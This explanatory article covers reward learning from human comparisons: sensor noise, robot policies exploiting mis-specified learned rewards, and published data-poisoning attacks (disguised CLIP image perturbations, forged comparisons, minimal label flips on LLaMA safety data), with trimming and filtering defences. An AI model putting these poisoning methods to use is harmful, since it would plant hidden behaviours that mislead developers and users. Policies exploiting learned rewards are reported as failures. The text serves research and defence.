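Stefanski and Carroll (1985), in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression*, studied the effect of noisy measurements for the Framingham Heart Study. In one group of men, about a quarter of the variation in blood pressure readings came from fluctuation within each person. The paper examines logistic regression without an intercept, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. Noise shrinks the weight in most designs, but when most outcomes are nearly certain it can enlarge the weight, which can't happen in linear regression.

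They also ran a simulation in which the noise variance was one third of the signal variance. The uncorrected estimate varied less than the corrected ones but was more biased, and they judged that the bias was the larger problem by 600 observations.

The factor λ understates the shrinkage when people's preferences are strong. If the features and the noise are normally distributed and v is the noise variance, a standard approximation is

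fitted weight ≈ λθ / √(1 + θ²λv/1.7²)

If the signal and noise variances are both 1, then λ = 0.5. A true weight of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.245, very close to half its size, while a true weight of 2 shrinks to about 0.77, well under half.

This fits the simulations in *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016), which tested a standard correction called regression calibration. In its simplest form, the correction divides the fitted weight by λ. With λ = 0.5, it recovered a true weight of 0.5 without bias, but its estimate of a true weight of 2 was still too low.

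If noise shrinks all the weights by the same factor, the order of the plans stays the same. Uneven noise changes the trade-offs between features. Suppose that people value two unrelated features equally, with true weights (1, 1), and that only the second feature's sensor is noisy, with noise variance equal to the signal variance. The formula above gives weights of about (0.92, 0.46), so the second weight is half the first. The table compares two plans in this invented example.

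| Plan | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Features (1, 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Features (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.69 |

The optimiser picks the first plan and loses 0.5 in true reward. It makes this mistake when λ for the second feature is below 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, which happens when the noise variance exceeds half the signal variance.

Noise in one feature can also distort the weights of others. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) traces this to correlation between the features, which also makes the noisy feature's own weight shrink by more than λ. If people care only about the second feature, the true weights are (0, 1). Suppose the first feature is measured accurately, the second is measured with noise, and their true values have a correlation of 0.6. With both signal variances and the noise variance equal to 1, linear regression gives weights of (0.37, 0.39). The irrelevant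 first feature gets almost as much weight as the second because it carries information about the second that the noise obscures. A plan with features (3, 0) then scores 1.10, higher than the 0.78 for a plan with features (0, 2), even though the first plan's true reward is 0.

Testing on held-out comparisons recorded by the same sensors won't reveal this distortion. The distorted weights are the best linear way to predict a choice from noisy readings, so they do well on a test set with the same noise. They fail when an optimiser raises the irrelevant feature without raising the relevant one.

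Measuring the noise requires repeated readings of the same quantity. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives an example with four blood pressure readings per woman. The readings gave a λ of 0.6, and the correction raised the estimated effect on a marker of kidney function from 1.18 to 2.04. A robotics team could record one trajectory several times with the same sensors.

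The correction makes the estimate less certain. In a logistic regression example on salt intake and high blood pressure, λ was 0.4. The odds ratio per gram of sodium rose from 1.04 to 1.12, but its 95% confidence interval widened from 1.00–1.09 to 0.99–1.27. A corrected reward weight may be closer to the truth on average but still too uncertain to decide between two plans.

### High test accuracy and a bad policy

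A learned reward can give weight to an irrelevant feature even if every sensor works. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

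The team generated trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour. They then compared every pair, using the task's known true reward to label each comparison. This gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons for training. They fitted a small neural network to these comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward for a million steps and another on the true reward. The table shows the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs.

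| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The gap arose because the optimiser found behaviour that the learned reward scored too highly, not because of poor optimisation. In Reacher, the learned reward gave an average score of 45.0 to the policy trained on it and only 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the first policy scored −42.7 and the second −5.6.

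That behaviour was fast spinning. In the training data, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. This did little harm on test comparisons, where speeds stayed in the usual range, but the policy could multiply the error by spinning far faster than any recorded trajectory. In general, an optimiser loses at most twice the largest reward error over the behaviours it can choose, but a test set drawn from the old behaviours doesn't measure that error. Removing the irrelevant features from Reacher greatly improved the policy.

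Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where a relevant feature caused the problem. The robot usually approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. The policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

None of these features was corrupted, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a bad sensor. It does show that test accuracy is weak evidence about the weights. Mistaken labels made this problem harder to see. In Feeding, Tien and colleagues compared a simulated labeller who chose according to Bradley–Terry with one who always chose correctly, and measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. On the kind of data used for reward learning, the reward learned from the noisy labeller was closer to the true reward (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states reached in policy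 training it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

Another of their experiments, which hid the food features from the reward model in Feeding, comes closer to a sensor fault. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing those features, so they were needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. For a linear reward fit, a food sensor stuck at one value would have the same effect as hiding the features, because its readings would cancel in x.

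Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the states in the comparison data, but performance got even worse because the optimiser exploited the penalty too. Results were better on HalfCheetah, a simpler task with a simulated running robot. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one.

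## What published attacks on comparison data achieved

Published studies of deliberate attacks differ widely in what the attacker can do. In one study, the attacker alters the images that people compare. In another, the attacker adds forged comparisons, and in three others, the attacker only reverses labels.

### Images that look harmless to people

*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) attacks text-to-image models. A trajectory here is a prompt with its image, and people compare two images for the same prompt. The attacker can submit images for comparison but can't change the labels. The goal is to make the model add something the user didn't ask for when the prompt contains a certain word, such as eyeglasses whenever it contains "old".

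Duan and colleagues exploited the encoder, CLIP, which maps images and text into a shared feature space. They altered a harmless image until CLIP gave it nearly the same features as an image with the unwanted content, while limiting the pixel changes so that the picture would still look like the original. They also generated the competing image with lower-quality settings, so that annotators would tend to reject it. An annotator might compare a sharp portrait of an old man without glasses with a poorer one and honestly choose the sharp one. But the reward model receives features close to those of a man with glasses, so it learns to reward glasses.

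Two checks described earlier do not detect this attack. Recomputing φ from the stored image gives the same misleading vector, and a new annotator would see the same image and probably make the same choice. Searching for unusually long vectors is also unlikely to help, because the altered image has features similar to a real image's.

Researchers call an attack clean-label if a person would still give the altered data the recorded label. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), attackers rarely verify this with human labels, which are hard to collect, and instead limit how noticeable the change is. Duan and colleagues reported three scores for the similarity between altered and original images, but these don't measure which image an annotator would choose. One of the scores, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, was 24 to 28 decibels. For ordinary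 8-bit images, that means a typical pixel error of about 10 to 15 brightness levels out of 255, which may be visible.

Duan and colleagues poisoned about 390 (3%) of 13,000 image pairs with human judgements. They trained a reward model, a small neural network on top of a fixed CLIP encoder, on this data and then used it to train two generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SD Turbo. The table shows how often the trained generator produced the unwanted content when the preferred images showed it openly and when the feature alteration hid it. The figures appear to be for eyeglasses on SD Turbo. Without an attack, SD Turbo produced eyeglasses in 11% of images.

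| Model that made the poisoned images | Content visible | Content hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v3.5 | 92% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97% | 73% |
| CogView4 | 100% | 83% |

Hiding the content therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 15 to 24 percentage points. The paper's wider results cover three goals and both generators. They appear to come from the visible version, because their eyeglasses figures for SD Turbo match the middle column exactly. Success rates in those results ranged from 17% to 100% on the prompts used in the attack and from 6% to 90% on new prompts containing the same trigger word. The weakest case was adding blood to pictures of traffic accidents, which succeeded 6% of the time on new prompts, compared with 2% without an attack.

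Duan and colleagues also tried poisoning 1% and 2% of the data. Success generally rose with the share of poisoned pairs, but some runs at 1% did better than runs at 2% or 3%. They attribute this partly to randomness in reinforcement learning, so small differences between their figures mean little.

The attack also changed the reward. On the poisoned pairs, the reward model scored the preferred image 0.90 to 0.98 higher than the rejected one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had trained on those pairs, so this shows only that it learned them.

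A linear reward on the same features could not learn to prefer glasses only when the prompt contains "old". Both images in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt's features cancel in x. The attack could still raise the weight on glasses, but it would do so for every prompt. Learning the conditional preference requires a network that combines prompt and image features, and proofs for linear rewards don't cover such a network.

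Duan and colleagues suggest three possible defences: searching for anomalies in the CLIP features, watching for unusual reward differences during training, and comparing the reward with a second model's judgement. They present these as ideas and leave anomaly detection in feature space to future work. Using a second model looks promising because the alteration targets CLIP, but an attacker who knows about it could try to fool both models.

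### Forged comparisons that enforce a policy

An attacker who can add whole comparisons chooses the two trajectories and the label. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* studies how many added comparisons would make the learner adopt a policy chosen by the attacker. It assumes that the attacker knows the existing data and the training method and can find two trajectories with any desired feature difference. The results are theorems about linear rewards and a simple class of policies, and the paper has no experiments.

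The answer rests on a limit that appeared earlier: a very long forged vector loses its pull once the model considers the forged choice probable. Suppose the attacker wants the fit to settle at particular weights θ. The pull of a forged comparison z at that point, multiplied by θ, is

θᵀz / (1 + exp(θᵀz)) ≤ 0.2785

The maximum occurs at θᵀz ≈ 1.28, so making the vector longer than that reduces its effect.

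The clean fit to the earlier 100 comparisons is θ ≈ 0.995. Suppose the attacker wants θ = −1. At θ = −1, the honest comparisons pull upwards with a total of 73 − 100·σ(−1) ≈ 46.1, so the attacker needs to add 46.1/0.2785, or 166, comparisons. Each has an x of about −1.2, which hardly stands out among honest values of 1.

If the learner picks the action with the highest reward, only the sign of θ matters, and one added comparison with x = −50 can reverse it. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes the attack harder, because reaching a target policy far from the reference requires larger reward differences to overcome the penalty.

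When the dataset already contains honest comparisons, the paper's upper bounds on the number of forged comparisons an attacker needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. If the attacker supplies the entire dataset, λ‖θ‖²/0.2785 comparisons, rounded up, are enough, where θ is the attacker's target vector of reward weights and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. For λ = 1 and a target of length 2, that is 15 comparisons.

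For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, the paper also proves a lower bound. Leaving out rounding and the attacker's tolerance for error, it is

forged comparisons ≥ λD²/0.2785 − n

Here D is the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference policy, and n is the number of existing comparisons. Subtracting n makes the bound weak for large datasets. With n = 10,000 and λ = 1, the bound is negative until D exceeds about 53. The paper acknowledges this and assumes that the target policy is far from the reference policy or the dataset is small.

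From these bounds, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* concludes that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. But if both methods use the same features, a short calculation shows that this advantage comes from the weight penalty. In DPO, β times the change in policy weights acts as the reward weights, where β is the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. A penalty of λ on the policy weights is therefore equivalent to a penalty of λ/β² on the reward weights, which is 100 times stronger when β = 0.1. An RLHF trainer who penalised reward weights that heavily would get the same protection, so the theorem doesn't show that skipping the reward model is itself a defence.

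### Reversed labels

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested what an attacker can achieve by flipping labels alone. The attacker tries to make the learned reward rank a target outcome above others (promotion) or below them (demotion). To make promotion difficult, they usually targeted the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest. Their simplest attacks flip the labels on comparisons involving outcomes similar to the target.

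The experiments covered safety comparisons for the language model LLaMA-7B, simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product reviews. The table gives approximate success rates for the best attack that promotes an outcome.

| Data and reward model | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
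| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 10% | 90% |
| Reacher and Walker2D, simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | up to nearly 50% |

The language-model result comes from a single run because of the computation required, while the other results are averages of five runs. In that dataset of 30,000 comparisons, 0.3% is about 90. Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme result to the data's limited set of prompts and responses, which produces many identical outcomes. A small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of the comparisons that determine one response's score.

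The attack also affected the policy. A language model trained on clean preferences gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. After Wu and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels, the trained model gave it 93% of the time, and 99% when they flipped 5%. Accuracy on test comparisons barely fell, and none of the defences they tried worked consistently.

The number of labels one person controls depends on how a project hires annotators. Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the open safety dataset they used. If each produced an equal share, four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it.

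### The fewest flips that reach a target

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from an attack that already works and look for one that produces the same reward with fewer flips. If φ is fixed and the reward is linear, flips affect the fit only through the sum of the z vectors of the flipped comparisons, so any two sets of flips with the same sum give the same reward.

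In the 100-comparison example, suppose an attacker flips ten of the 73 choices for τ1 and four of the 27 choices against it. That leaves 67 choices for τ1 and 33 against, so θ ≈ 0.71. Flipping only six of the 73 gives the same counts, because eight of the 14 flips cancel out.

Attacks require smaller changes to the labels when the number of features, d, is low relative to the number of comparisons, N. A smaller set of flips has to match the original sum in all d entries, but the attacker can choose among N labels. When N is much larger than d, many combinations of label changes match the sum, and some of them are small. When there are at least as many independent features as comparisons, only the original set matches.

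Kusaka and colleagues turn the argument into bounds. Let a be a list of N numbers that records the original attack: −1 where it changed a choice for τ1 into a choice for τ0, +1 for the reverse, and 0 elsewhere. Let p be the projection of a onto the d-dimensional space spanned by the features, which is the only part of the attack that affects the fit. Then

‖p‖₂² / ‖p‖∞ ≤ fewest flips ≤ flips in the original attack

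where ‖p‖₂ is the length of p and ‖p‖∞ its largest entry in absolute value. In the example, each of the 100 entries of p is (−10 + 4)/100 = −0.06. The lower bound is 100 × 0.0036/0.06 = 6, which is exactly the number needed. In general, the calculation lets the attacker adjust label probabilities by fractions, and rounding them to whole flips can weaken the attack.

To test this on real data, Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make language models write longer answers. They reduced the number of flips and trained models on the resulting data with DPO. The number of comparisons per feature in the table is the dataset's size divided by the model's feature dimension.

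| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
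| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in flips grows with the number of comparisons per feature in every row. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, the method did not reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than there were training comparisons. The reduced attacks on HH-RLHF also lost some of their effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, the increase in answer length was half as large with 30% fewer flips.

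Kusaka and colleagues also prove that, with φ fixed, adding features to an existing set never makes it easier for an attacker to reach the same target reward. The drawback of this defence is that the data then have to cover more directions. If training can change φ, the attack is much easier in the worst case, because the attacker may have to match only one number instead of d. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic as a forecast, because ordinary training may never find the features that make such an attack work.

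### When an attacker with few flips must fail

Yang and colleagues use the fixed change that a label flip makes to the DPO gradient, described earlier, to prove that some attacks are impossible. Let g be the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target policy. That policy becomes the optimum only if the changes from the flipped labels add up to −g. If each trajectory's feature vector has length at most 1, one flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. For β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips.

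A sharper condition takes the directions of the changes into account. An attacker with K flips must fail if

(‖g‖ − t)² > B²·(K + μK(K − 1))

Here t is the gradient error the attacker can tolerate, and B is the largest change one flip can cause. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between the changes from any two comparisons. It is 0 if all the changes are perpendicular to each other and 1 if at least two lie along the same line.

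For B = 1 and ten flips, the condition limits the total change to 3.2 if μ = 0, to 5.3 if μ = 0.2 and to 10 if μ = 1. The learner is therefore better protected when comparisons are diverse than when they are near-duplicates, which fits what Wu and colleagues found in the safety data. But μ is a maximum, so a single duplicated comparison in the dataset raises it to 1, and for a given B the limit then depends only on the number of flips. Yang and colleagues give an alternative condition that depends on the whole set of changes and is less sensitive to one duplicate. Under this condition, the attack fails if ‖g‖ − t exceeds √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of changes, which measures how strongly the changes can line up in one direction.

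A trainer can calculate B, μ and the spectral norm even from poisoned data, because flips only reverse the signs of the vectors. Calculating g requires the clean labels, which a trainer who suspects flips doesn't have. The guarantee also covers one target policy at a time, so an attacker who can't reach one harmful policy may still reach another. If neither condition holds, an attack may or may not exist.

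Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on small subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They flipped a few labels and used the resulting policy as the target, so they knew that a successful attack existed. They tested both of their search methods on a set of 50 comparisons with seven flipped labels (14%). Both methods recovered exactly those seven flips, and the retrained policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. This shows that the searches work on small problems, but not that an attacker could reach any policy they wanted with so few flips.

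### Comparing the attacks

Flipping a label has the same effect on the fit as swapping the two trajectories, so an attacker who can freely rewrite the features of the same number of comparisons can achieve at least as much as one who flips labels. How much more depends on the goal. In the 100-comparison example, reversing the sign of θ takes 24 flips but only one rewritten comparison with x = −50, while pushing θ all the way to −1 takes 47 flips or 46 rewritten comparisons.

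The floor doesn't apply to an attacker who can only add comparisons, because additions leave every honest choice in place. Reaching θ = −1 by addition takes 166 comparisons, more than three times the number of flips needed. The floor also doesn't apply to BadReward's attacker, who can make only small pixel changes and can't change comparisons that other people submitted.

The published success rates aren't comparable across attacks because the studies measured different things. Duan and colleagues counted images with unwanted content, Wu and colleagues measured how one outcome ranked against others, and Kusaka and colleagues measured the length of answers. Results also varied within Wu and colleagues' study, where flipping the labels on 0.3% of one dataset succeeded completely, but flipping 10% of another succeeded only about half the time. BadReward's 83% success rate at 3% poisoning therefore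 isn't evidence that disguised images are a weaker attack than flipped labels. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same data and reward model, with the same goal and the same number of altered comparisons.

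## Fitting the reward when some features are corrupted

A trainer who suspects forged comparisons can leave out the ones that the reward model fits worst. This works only if the model is roughly right to begin with. If a forged comparison has already skewed the fit, the model will fit the genuine ones worst, and the trainer will leave those out instead.

### Trimming and refitting

Trimmed maximum likelihood fits the reward to the (1 − ε) share of comparisons that it explains best. It chooses the weights θ and the retained set S together, maximising

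Σ log P(o | x) over the comparisons in S, where S holds (1 − ε)N of them

Nobody can try every possible S, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ ways to drop 100 comparisons out of 10,000. The usual algorithm instead alternates between two easy steps. It starts from some θ, keeps the (1 − ε)N comparisons most probable under that θ, refits θ to them, and repeats until the likelihood stops improving.

In the example of 100 comparisons with one forged x = −50, the other 99 have x = 1, with 72 choices for τ1 and 27 against, and the trainer trims one comparison. If the algorithm starts at the clean fit, θ ≈ 0.995, the choice in the forged comparison has a probability close to zero. The algorithm therefore drops that comparison and refits, which gives θ = ln(72/27) ≈ 0.98. The next round drops the same comparison, so θ stays the same.

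Now suppose the algorithm starts at −0.004, the ordinary fit to the corrupted data. As shown earlier, the forged choice fits better at this value than any honest one, and the 72 choices for τ1 fit worst. It drops one of the 72, refits to about −0.005, and stays there.

In this example, only the sign of the starting value matters. The forged choice is the least probable of the 100 choices when θ is positive and the most probable when θ is negative. At θ = 0, every choice has probability one half.

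The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues starts from zero, where all comparisons fit equally well. If it breaks this tie at random, it has a 1% chance of dropping the forged comparison in the first round. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the sign of the first refitted estimate. With x = −50, the estimate is negative and the algorithm gets stuck, but with x = −20 it is positive, so the second round removes the forged comparison. Starting from zero, trimming recovers from any single forged x between −44 and 0.

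The procedure can stop at the wrong answer, θ ≈ −0.005, even though that answer doesn't solve the trimmed problem. The retained comparisons have a total log-likelihood of −68.6 there, compared with −58.0 at θ ≈ 0.98. Running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest likelihood would give the right answer here. With many features there are too many directions to try, so it would be better to start from a fit to a small set of comparisons that someone has checked by hand.

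Trimming also distorts the fit when nothing is corrupted, because it removes honest dissent. Trimming one of the 100 clean comparisons raises θ from 0.995 to ln(73/26) ≈ 1.03. Trimming ten raises it to 1.46, and trimming 20 raises it to 2.34. If the trainer trims all 27 dissenting comparisons, θ grows without bound. Setting ε somewhat above the expected share of corruption is prudent, but a large margin makes people's preferences look stronger than they are.

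### From trimming alone to filtering first

The first version of Mandal and colleagues' paper, from February 2024, used trimming alone to fit the reward. In its corruption model, the attacker could already change features as well as labels.

The paper appeared in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. The proceedings abstract by Mandal and colleagues lists manipulated trajectory features among the attacks it covers. But in their conference slides, they still fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, without treating the features first. The slides give an error of order ε^(1−o(1)), nearly proportional to ε, and on the order of 1/ε² rounds for the alternating algorithm, ignoring logarithmic factors. The conference version therefore appears to have used the original method.

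In the July 2026 revision, Mandal and colleagues write that alternating optimisation succeeds only when the preferences alone are corrupted. Before trimming, the revised method robustly estimates the feature covariance, rescales the features and filters out suspicious ones. As the x = −50 example shows, the first refit can otherwise go wrong before trimming has removed anything.

The guarantee for trimming comes from *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Das, Kong and Sen, 2022), which also warns that corrupted features are hard to recognise from the likelihood. In their multi-agent paper of March 2026, Nika and colleagues cite it for an error of order ε^(1−o(1)) and fit each agent's reward by trimming alone. Their attacker may also rewrite features, so the warning in the later revision applies to their reward step too. They use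 only linear rewards, partly because they know of no corruption-robust maximum likelihood method beyond generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

### Whitening and filtering

The revised Algorithm 1 has six steps:

1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate Σ, the average of xxᵀ over honest comparisons, with a method that tolerates outliers.
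3. Multiply each x in the second part by Σ̂^(−1/2), where Σ̂ is the estimate.
4. Filter the rescaled vectors.
5. Fit θ to the remaining comparisons by trimmed maximum likelihood.
6. Use the fitted reward and the third part of the data to choose a policy.

The random split spreads the corruption roughly evenly across the three parts. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons are corrupted, each part contains about 33 of them, though one might contain 40. The ε used for each part should allow for this variation.

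The rescaling in step 3, called whitening, gives honest difference vectors an average squared size of about 1 in every direction. A vector then stands out if it is much larger than honest vectors usually are in its direction. Suppose honest pairs typically differ by 1 in the first feature and by 0.05 in the second. A forged x of (0, 1) has an ordinary length before whitening, but afterward its length is 1/0.05 = 20.

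The estimate of Σ must be robust because forged vectors inflate an ordinary average, which makes them harder to detect. One forged (0, 1) among 100 comparisons raises the average square of the second feature from 0.0025 to about 0.0125, which reduces the forged vector's whitened length from 20 to 9. With ten such forgeries, the average is about 0.10 and each has a whitened length of only 3.1, which is barely unusual.

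Algorithm 1 estimates the average of xxᵀ, but the supporting lemma uses the covariance of x. The two are equal only if x has mean zero. A trainer can bring the mean of x close to zero by swapping the two trajectories in a random half of the comparisons and reversing the label o in each. This doesn't change the fit, which depends only on o·x. In the 100-comparison example, about half the honest values become −1, and their labels are reversed.

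Filtering then removes vectors that inflate the variance in some direction. The usual filter finds the direction in which the whitened data vary most and stops if the variance there is close to 1. Otherwise it removes vectors far out in that direction and checks again. This works because a small group of vectors can't move the mean far without adding a lot of variance. If 1% of the vectors lie 50 units out in the same direction, they shift the mean by 0.5 but add about 25 to the variance.

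The filter aims for a property called stability. A set of vectors is (ε, ρ)-stable around a centre μ if the following two conditions hold for every direction v of length 1 and every subset that keeps at least a (1 − ε) share of the vectors:

- |average of vᵀ(x − μ)| ≤ ρ
- |average of (vᵀ(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ ρ²/ε

In other words, removing any fraction ε of the vectors hardly changes the mean or the variance in any direction. For example, suppose a set has 50 values of 1 and 50 values of −1, with μ = 0 and ε = 0.01. Removing any one value moves the mean by about 0.01 and leaves the average square at 1, so ρ can be about 0.01. If one value becomes −50, the mean moves to about −0.5 and the average square rises to about 26, so the set is stable only for ρ of about 0.5 or more.

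Mandal and colleagues prove that uncorrupted whitened vectors are stable if their distribution has light tails and Σ̂ is accurate enough. Filtering is supposed to restore stability after an attacker destroys it.

Algorithm 2 runs the earlier alternating procedure on the filtered data. Starting at θ = 0, it alternates between keeping the comparisons that the current θ explains best and refitting θ with its length capped at √(Hd). It stops when a refit raises the log-likelihood by no more than ε². Before computing probabilities, it multiplies the whitened vectors by Σ̂^(1/2) to recover the original x, so whitening affects which comparisons pass the filter but not the likelihood of those that remain.

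Filtering and trimming catch different kinds of corruption. In the earlier example, a forged x = −3 adds only about 0.08 to the average square, so a filter might well miss it. Trimming removes it, because the ordinary fit drops only to 0.84, and at that value the forged choice is the least probable. The filter catches a forged x = −50, which trimming can't.

The two steps also have different side effects. A filter uses only x, so if it discards an honest comparison, the trainer loses data but the remaining choices still follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Trimming also uses the label, so it selectively discards dissenting choices.

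Filtering can discard honest comparisons that involve rare features. Suppose honest pairs differ in some safety-related feature only once in 1,000 comparisons, by one unit. The average squared difference is 0.001, so those comparisons have a whitened length of about 32 and look like outliers. If up to 1% of the data may be corrupted, an attacker could have produced ten times as many such comparisons, and no method that uses only the features can distinguish the honest ones from the corrupted ones.

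### Where the proof uses stability

The proof first has to show that the likelihood is nearly flat at θ when Algorithm 2 stops. A small gain from refitting usually means that the slope is small, but a steep slope can also produce a small gain if the likelihood curves very sharply. The forged x = −50 can contribute 2,500/4 = 625 to the curvature, while the 99 honest comparisons together contribute at most about 25. Stability rules out such sharp curvature by limiting the average of xxᵀ over every large retained set. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the slope towards the true weights θ* is of order Lε, where L is the maximum length of an honest difference vector, unless θ is already very close to θ*.

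The proof then limits the pull of corrupted comparisons that survive both filtering and trimming. Averaged over the dataset, their pull is at most

√ε · √(largest eigenvalue of (1/N)·Σ xxᵀ over the surviving corrupted comparisons)

In the 100-comparison example, if x = −50 survives, the product is 0.1 × √25 = 0.5, but if x = −1 survives, it is only 0.1 × √0.01 = 0.01. Stability keeps the eigenvalue of order ε·log(1/ε), up to factors for coverage and feature length, so the product is nearly proportional to ε.

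Finally, the honest comparisons must cover every direction to counteract this pull. Let ξL be a lower bound on the average of (vᵀx)² over honest pairs, for every unit vector v. The proof shows that the curvature from the retained honest comparisons is at least (ξ/4 − ε)·L·e^(−2L). Dividing the pull by the curvature gives the error in θ.

### The error bound in numbers

With probability at least 1 − δ, the revised method's error satisfies

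‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C·(ε/ξ)·exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

C is an unspecified constant. Mandal and colleagues state the bound without the 2L in their main text, but the 2L appears in their appendix proof.

The result needs several conditions. The coverage constant ξ must be at least 5ε, which keeps ξ/4 − ε positive. The difference vectors must have light tails, in the sense that extreme values are rare relative to the variance in each direction. The number of comparisons must be at least of order

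H^(3/2)·(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

For one step, ten features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 130,000 comparisons before multiplying by the constant factor. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for Atari. The stability proof requires more, on the order of d³/ε², which is 10 million for the same values.

The coverage condition is stricter than it looks. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the average square of each feature's difference must be at least 0.05. No difference exceeds 1, so every feature must differ in at least 5% of honest pairs. The number of features is limited as well. The average squares over all d directions add up to at most L², and each is at least ξL, so d can't exceed L/ξ. Combined with ξ ≥ 5ε, this gives

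d ≤ L/(5ε)

The theorem therefore covers at most 20 features in this case. If the features were the 768 entries of a language model's last hidden state, rescaled so that L = 1, the allowed corruption would be about 0.026%.

The table evaluates the bound for δ = 0.05 with C set to 1.

| Length limit L | Corrupted share ε | Bound on the error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.0/ξ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.15/ξ |
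| √50 ≈ 7.1 | 0.01 | about 190,000/ξ |

The last row uses L = √H, as Mandal and colleagues do, for trajectories of 50 steps. Since ξ can't exceed 1/d when L = 1, the first row allows an error of at least 10 with ten features. But the algorithm and the model both limit the length of θ to √10 ≈ 3.2 in that case, so no estimate can be more than 6.3 from the true θ.

Even with a smaller C, the bound would be too loose to be useful, because the last line of the proof contains an extra term, 3/ξ, that the stated result leaves out. For ten features and ξ = 0.1, this term alone gives an error of about 148.

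The factor e^(2L) also depends on the proof's assumption that reward differences never exceed L. With weights of length up to 3.2, reward differences could reach 3.2L, and the factor would have to be larger.

The theorem establishes how quickly the bound shrinks as corruption decreases. In the first two rows, cutting the corruption by a factor of ten cuts the bound by a factor of almost seven. A trainer can't use the theorem to decide whether a particular reward is accurate enough.

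### The cost of estimating the covariance

For step 2, Mandal and colleagues use a 2025 theorem by Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel. The theorem's algorithm takes a parameter t, which must be a power of two. Its relative error is at most s·t·ε^(1−2/t), where s depends on the tails of the distribution. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in dᵗ and 1/ε, and its running time is Nd raised to a power polynomial in t.

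A larger t improves the accuracy but soon makes the running time impractical. To get an error of order ε·log(1/ε), t has to be about log(1/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01. The nearest choices are 4 and 8, which give error limits of 40% and 25% when s = 1. Under the optimistic assumption that the power in the running time is just t, 10,000 comparisons with ten features take 10²⁰ operations for t = 4 and 10⁴⁰ for t = 8. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the first would take about 28 hours and the second far longer than the age of the universe.

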